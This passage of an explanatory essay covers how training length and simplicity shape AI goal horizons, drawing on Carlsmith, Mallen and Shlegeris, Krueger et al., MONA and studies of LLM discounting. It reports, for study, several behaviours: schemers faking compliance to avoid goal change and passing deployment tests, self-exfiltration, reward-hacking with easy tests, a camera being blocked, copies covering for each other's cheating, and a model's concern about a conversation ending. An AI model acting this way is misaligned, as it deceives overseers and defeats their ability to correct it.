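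"Polynomial time" can also be misleading, because the time is polynomial in the number of possible situations, which is enormous for a realistic agent. One planning method avoids depending on that number by sampling possible futures from a simulator, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon, according to a formula in the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, the formula gives very roughly 400,000 samples for γ = 0.5 and 10^57 for γ = 0.9.

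A stationary policy doesn't have to be simple either. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a world whose rules consist of a few straight-line pieces, but whose best policy has exponentially many pieces. The value of the best policy, plotted against the agent's situation, is a fractal. No network of polynomial size can represent the policy well enough to earn the best possible reward. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs problems whose rules are easy to represent but whose best policy is NP-complete to compute.

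### One planner or many habits

If training favours simple behaviour, goals whose next action is easy to score should often have the advantage, because they need no clock, forecast or planner. A discounted goal also needs no clock, but its behaviour can become more intricate as the discount factor γ approaches 1. A goal with a fixed deadline can require a clock. The order is different when goals are ranked by the length of their descriptions in a language where leaving out the deadline saves bits. The goal with no time limit is then the simplest.

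The behavioural ranking has many exceptions. A next-action goal loses its advantage if its score includes a long forecast, and a deadline adds little if the agent already has a clock or the deadline is far away. The ranking also applies to the best policies for each goal, while a trained network only has to do well enough in the situations it meets. Two collectors that behave identically throughout training can still compute different functions, because they may differ in situations that never came up. A preference for simple functions could favour the one that extends its behaviour to new situations more simply.

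The whole network may also be simpler with a long-term goal, even if each choice takes more work. Suppose, for illustration, that a stamp collector needs 30 bits for each habit, such as answering dealers promptly or saving money before an auction, and that a planner with a goal needs 30,000 bits in total. The planner then takes fewer bits if the collector would need more than 1,000 habits. It can also handle situations for which the collector has no habit.

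Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that, for some tasks, policies with too little computing time can match the best policy in training yet do arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer tasks. They argue that such policies learn rules of thumb because they lack the time to run the correct algorithm.

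Ghugare and colleagues also built a small network that applies the same block of parameters repeatedly before choosing an action, so it can compute for longer without becoming larger. In some tests, agents trained on short tasks, such as putting a few boxes in place, then faced longer ones where every box was out of place. The small network generalised better to the longer tasks than ordinary networks, including some with up to five times as many parameters. This result supports reusable procedures over separate habits, but it doesn't show that the procedures were planners, because the researchers did not look for goals inside their networks.

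Even if a planner replaces the habits, its goal needn't extend indefinitely into the future, because most of the simplification comes from having a planner at all. A long-term goal has an advantage only over next-action goals that would need a separate score for each kind of situation. The planner is also slower than the habits, because at each step it has to work out an action that a habit would supply immediately.

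## Which time horizons training produces

Simplicity can decide between goals only when they earn about the same reward, so its influence depends on how often long-term and short-term goals conflict in training. Suppose a developer trains an AI to collect stamps in one-day episodes and rewards it each evening for that day's stamps. Each action brings in R stamps by the evening and L stamps later. An AI that wants the most stamps today picks the action with the highest R, while one that wants the most stamps over all time picks the action with the highest R + L.

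| Action | R | L | R + L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the local shop | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Visit a dealer | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Found a stamp club | 4 | 40 | 44 |

If only the shop and the dealer are available, both collectors visit the dealer, and the developer can't tell them apart by their rewards. If they can also found a club, the long-term collector does so and ends the day with 4 stamps instead of 12. Training then makes that collector less likely to found clubs. The 40 later stamps arrive after the update, so they can't affect it.

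A collector that never gets the chance to found a club can keep its long-term goal. But Carlsmith notes that it may lose some reward by wasting effort on consequences that training doesn't respond to.

### Two routes past the end of an episode

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways in which a model could come to care about what happens after its episode. In the first, the goal arises for other reasons and only later gives the model a motive to score well in training. For example, a model could come to want gold coins over all time before it understands that it is in training. Such a goal could also form after the model understands how its training works, as when a model that does scientific work comes to want to understand as much about the universe as it can. It may then conclude that it will learn more in the long run if it scores well now.

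On the second route, training produces the long-term goal because that goal gives the model a reason to do what training rewards. Suppose the collector wants only blue stamps, and only those it can get today. It passes up good red ones, so its reward is lower than it could be. Training could raise the reward by making it want stamps of every colour, or by removing the time limit on its goal. A collector that wants blue stamps for ever, and understands its training, has a reason to collect every colour for now so that nobody changes its goal.

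Carlsmith doubts that training would easily find the second change, because training adjusts a network in tiny steps that each raise the reward. Extending the collector's horizon from one day to two doesn't help if the developers will still be able to retrain it in two days' time. A longer horizon helps only once it is long enough to make protecting the goal worthwhile, and there may be no path of small improvements leading there. He doesn't rule it out, though, and describes an intermediate case in which one long-term drive among many starts to motivate the network to go along with training. Training then gives that drive more and more of the network because each increase raises the reward.

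The length of a goal's description matters mainly on the first route, where the reward doesn't favour the long-term goal, so something else has to. One candidate is that a goal without a deadline is shorter to describe. On the second route, the long-term goal gets more reward than the goal it replaces. If only a strange or very ambitious goal would make the model do what training rewards, Carlsmith expects training to produce such a goal, however few goals would work.

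If a model develops long-term goals early, developers can train against them before it understands its situation. For example, they can offer it 20 stamps next week in exchange for 5 today, and train it not to accept. Carlsmith calls this a reason for optimism, though he isn't sure such offers would be varied and thorough enough in practice. The method works less well later, because a model that understands the offer may turn it down to protect its goal.

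### Longer episodes

If an episode lasts a month, training can directly penalise a model for ignoring consequences up to a month away. It still can't penalise the model for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion, because no update can depend on that. Carlsmith concludes that the basic argument against goals that outlast the episode is as strong for month-long episodes as for five-minute ones.

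He nevertheless suspects that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them develops a habit of reasoning about distant consequences and gets better at predicting them, so if a long-term goal needs many supporting habits and beliefs, the model will already have more of them. He also has a hazier intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes, but he says he can't justify it. He considered arguing from simplicity, but found it unclear that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month". The answer depends on the units. Counted in minutes, the gamma code needs 5 bits for five minutes and 31 bits for a 30-day month, but a model that already has a concept of a month can refer to it with a short name.

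Longer episodes can also make short-term goals more dangerous. A model that seeks reward only for its current episode has a reason to help seize control of the reward process if the attempt would increase its reward before the episode ends, and a month-long episode leaves much more time for that than a five-minute one.

Some tasks would need training episodes that are too long to run. A company that wants an AI to maximise next year's profit can't run thousands of year-long episodes. It can instead reward each short stretch of work according to how profitable a manager expects it to be, so the reward depends on a long-run forecast, as in Ngo's argument. Carlsmith describes this as a deliberate attempt to make an AI care about results that training never observes. The AI might come to care about the profit itself, or only about the manager's opinion.

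He adds that forecasts make it harder to control which long-term goal the AI acquires. A manager may be able to judge that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to outsiders. A reward given after three years could take the harm into account, but training on the forecast gives the same reward to an AI that would avoid the harm and one that wouldn't.

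### Selection by behaviour

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris put the effects of reward and simplicity into one framework. They treat an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A simple pattern might make a robot reach for litter whenever it sees some. A more general kind, which they call a motivation, favours actions the AI believes will lead to a particular result. Training strengthens a pattern if the behaviour it causes earns reward. A pattern is "fit" to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern still having influence once developers deploy the AI.

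Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Three kinds of motivation could lead it to earn the most reward:

- a fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else closely tied to gaining influence over the AI's behaviour;
- a schemer wants something that this influence would later make possible, such as a great many paperclips in the distant future;
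- a kludge is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, whose combined effect is high reward.

A fitness-seeker that wants reward for its current episode has a short-term goal, a schemer has a long-term one, and a kludge may have no particular horizon. If all three behave identically in training, they get the same reward, so reward can't determine which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris call the other factors that might determine this "implicit priors".

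| Consideration | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Simplicity: one general motive may take fewer parameters than many narrow ones | Fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges |
| Number of goals: a great many different long-term goals lead to scheming | Schemers over fitness-seekers |
| Speed: a model can save computation by not reasoning about distant goals | Fitness-seekers over schemers, and perhaps kludges over both |

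Simplicity here favours general motives over collections of narrow ones, but not long-term goals over short-term ones, because wanting reward today is about as general as wanting paperclips for ever. Leaving out a deadline might give the schemer a further advantage, but the framework includes no estimate of that advantage.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to updating a prior in the light of evidence, and a toy calculation shows what this could mean for the missing deadline. Start with the earlier odds of 32 to 1 in favour of a goal with no time limit. Suppose each episode multiplies a goal's weight by e^(η·r), where r is the reward it earns and η is the strength of selection. If the two goals conflict in a fraction f of episodes, and each conflict costs the long-term goal c stamps, then after n episodes the odds are about

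32 · e^(−η·c·f·n) to 1.

If η = 0.1 and the goals conflict in every hundredth episode, with a loss of one stamp each time, the odds are even after about 3,500 episodes. If they conflict in every ten-thousandth episode, this takes about 350,000 episodes. If they never conflict, the odds stay at 32 to 1. Training adjusts a single network and doesn't keep a list of weighted goals, so these figures only illustrate the pattern that a small advantage in simplicity lasts as long as conflicts are rare. A schemer that understands its training can make conflicts rare by choosing the rewarded action every time.

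In practice, schemers may not manage this. Mallen and Shlegeris expect some of them to give up reward for other opportunities, such as copying themselves out of the developers' control, or to mistake a test for a real chance to seize power. Training or the developers may then remove them. A kludge or a reward-seeker has less need to judge which situation it is in.

Developers also select between models after training, when they decide which to release. For example, they might test a model by credibly offering it high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward would accept, giving the developers a reason not to release it, while a schemer would decline because it needs to be released to pursue its long-term goal. Unless the developers have another way to detect schemers, such tests can favour long-term goals even if training did not.

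The framework is theoretical and doesn't use measurements of how often each kind of motivation arises. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that today's models earn well below the maximum reward, partly because they never try some of the tricks that would earn more. The order of events may also matter, since a model that developers catch cheating early in training may never try subtler cheating that would have gone unnoticed. A commenter adds that the framework leaves out reflection, in which a model might think over its own motives and revise them.

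### Estimates for AIs that want reward

A forum post from March 2026 applies similar reasoning to AIs that want reward for its own sake. It gives rough probabilities, based on the author's judgement about near-future systems, for how broadly such an AI would interpret "my reward".

| What the AI wants | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reward for its present episode only | 55% |
| Reward beyond its episode, and it behaves strategically in training to protect this goal | 25% |
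| Reward beyond its episode, without protecting the goal | 20% |

The percentages cover only AIs that want reward, so they don't give the chance that an AI in general will have a long-term goal. Even an AI in the last two rows may care about other copies of itself without caring about the distant future.

The wider goal, reward for all of a model's copies, may come first, since the model may learn to think of all its copies as itself before it learns to seek reward. Whether this goal lasts depends on how much episodes affect one another. Suppose several copies work on the same program, and each gets reward only for its own part. A copy that wants reward for all of them may stop to help another and earn less itself. It may also lose time, or get caught, trying to tamper with the grading so that later episodes score higher. Training discourages both behaviors. If each episode runs in isolation,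 these conflicts rarely arise, and the wider goal can survive even if the model does nothing to protect it.

A model can also keep the wider goal by passing up chances to help other copies until training is over. The post argues that this is harder for an AI that wants reward than for one that wants paperclips. Training offers hardly any paperclips, so an AI that wants them has little to gain by taking risks before its release. An AI that wants reward constantly has chances to get it for other copies, for instance by covering up their cheating, but its own reward suffers each time it does so. However, it already has to understand how developers check its work, which is most of what it needs to know to protect its goal.

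The author leans towards the narrower goal for three reasons: near-future models probably won't be very good at protecting their goals, training can probably change what a model counts as itself quite easily, and some episodes will probably interact. The author also mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with that conversation. None of these reasons depends on the narrower goal having a shorter description.

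### Learners trained only for immediate reward

Experiments can show how the training procedure affects an agent's horizon. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* uses a prisoner's dilemma in which agents play against their past selves. Defecting adds half a point to the present reward and takes one point off the next, so an agent that always defects gets −1/2 at every step, and one that always cooperates gets 0.

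Krueger and colleagues tested several learning methods. The simplest was REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely the more reward it earns. In some runs they added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the learners. One kind, population-based training, runs many learners side by side and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth every T steps.

| Learner, with γ = 0 | Outer loop | Result |
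|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | Almost never learns to cooperate |
| REINFORCE | Population-based training | Often cooperates, especially with many learners and short intervals |
| REINFORCE | A second REINFORCE process that maximises total reward over T steps | Cooperates only if T is above 1 |
| Q-learning, ordinary start | None | Always learns to defect |
| Q-learning, special start | None | Mostly cooperates in 10 of 30 runs |

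The third row's result arises because the inner process counts only one step, while the outer process counts T steps and so favours learners that do well over the whole interval. If one learner in a group of cooperators switches to defecting, it gains half a point on the first step, then scores half a point less than the others on each further step that it defects. Population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1, probably because, like Q-learning, it credits present choices with the results of similar past ones.

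The researchers gave each Q-learning agent an artificial memory of having defected after a defection, and set the initial situation as if the agent had just cooperated. Cooperation then persisted in some runs for 50,000 steps, whereas every agent learned to defect without this setup.

These experiments test the effect of incentives. In this experiment, a REINFORCE learner's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, so it had no goal whose description could be long or short. With the same γ and rewards, the same learner became short-sighted or far-sighted depending on the setup around it.

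Krueger and colleagues mostly removed the effect by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different learner. Cooperation fell to nearly the level without an outer loop, although it still reached 20 per cent in groups of ten learners with T = 1. The same remedy made no significant difference in their simulation of a news site, where a program predicted which articles people would click on and its choices gradually changed their interests. There, population-based training made the program more accurate and also shifted readers' interests further, but only once its accuracy passed 60 per cent.

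Developers who train several versions of a model and keep the best one act as a kind of outer loop. If they compare the versions on a month's results, their choice can favour plans that work well over a month, even if every episode lasted a day. Choosing one version out of 32 supplies at most 5 bits of selection, which is far less than training supplies but equal to the number of bits assumed necessary to specify "stop after".

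### Cutting the link to later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead shortened the horizon over which training optimises. They used the method Lindner described, in which the foresight comes from a supervisor's approval. In each comparison, they gave two agents the same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited each step with the rewards that followed it, while MONA credited each step only with its own reward.

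In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how well they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended on how many tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

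The researchers started the model with a prompt saying it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it much. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried and learned. Both versions tried the trick with easy tests, so MONA's advantage didn't come from never discovering it.

A second experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for every step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the developers intend the agent to push in only one. But the agent can use one box to block the camera and then push both into the hole. By these figures, blocking the camera earns the agent more points if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

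With good approval scores and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed a single box in. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon that was long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

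Like the prisoner's dilemma, these experiments test incentives. They show that the horizon of the training signal can change what an agent learns even when the rewards and the model stay the same, but they don't show what the agent's goal is. A model that writes good tests under MONA might have the goal of getting a high next score or of making good software in general.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive to exploit the reward over several steps, but that a model with a stable character from other training might still do so. Mallen and Shlegeris go further, arguing that rewarding each step of the work instead of its results makes no difference to how well schemers do in training, because a schemer pursues whatever currently gains it influence. A short horizon in training is therefore stronger evidence that the training didn't teach a model long-term plans than that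 the model didn't already have a long-term goal.

MONA also prevents an agent from learning excellent strategies whose early steps look bad to the supervisor. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a blunder and later admired. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still catch most misbehaviour by monitoring.

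### What language models choose when they can wait

Researchers have also asked language models how they value the future, usually by offering a choice between a sum of money now and a larger one later. The answers reflect both the human writing that the models learned from and their later training. None of these studies varies the length of a training episode or of a goal's description, so they are better evidence about imitation than about incentives or simplicity.

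The studies disagree even on whether models are more patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and all the models it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the opposite, with discount rates a third to an eighth of people's. They used a standard questionnaire that measures delays in days. At the human rate of about 0.013, a sum loses half its value if it arrives 77 days late, compared with roughly 230 to 620 days at the models' rates. The two studies used different questions and models, so the contrast doesn't show that models have grown more patient over time.

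In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues measured how models discount delayed money. They offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, then worked out how much a model would need to be offered to wait for each delay. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future, since hyperbolic discounting leaves more value at long delays than a constant discount rate that starts at the same level. With a starting rate of 0.05 per month, a hyperbolic discount would leave a quarter of the value after 60 months, while a constant rate would leave about a twentieth.

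The same curve has other explanations. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, so a model that predicts human choices well would show the same pattern. Uncertainty about whether the money will arrive can produce it too. The main analysis excludes models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, and there may be many of these. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether models wait more often when the extra payment is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most of them, including several that reason before answering, did not do so consistently.

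Prompts can also change a model's time preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models with prompts that emphasised either the future or the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later options when the prompt emphasised the future, but only partly adapted their choices to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for. The same models favoured the future when deciding for themselves as AIs. These preferences are weak evidence of a fixed long-term goal because a prompt can change them so easily.

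Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could keep to a deadline someone else had set. A model chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. The money was for a purpose with a deadline one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the ten-year option between 47 and 53 per cent of the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as o3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a crude rule that failed for longer deadlines.

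The mistakes occurred despite an internal representation of time. Inside Qwen3-4B, the researchers found that time spans from seconds to centuries formed clusters in the right order. A simple classifier reading one of its layers could tell short-term from long-term choices with 99 per cent accuracy. Adding a signal to a slightly earlier layer made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times higher. A network can therefore contain a usable representation of a deadline without that deadline limiting its choices.
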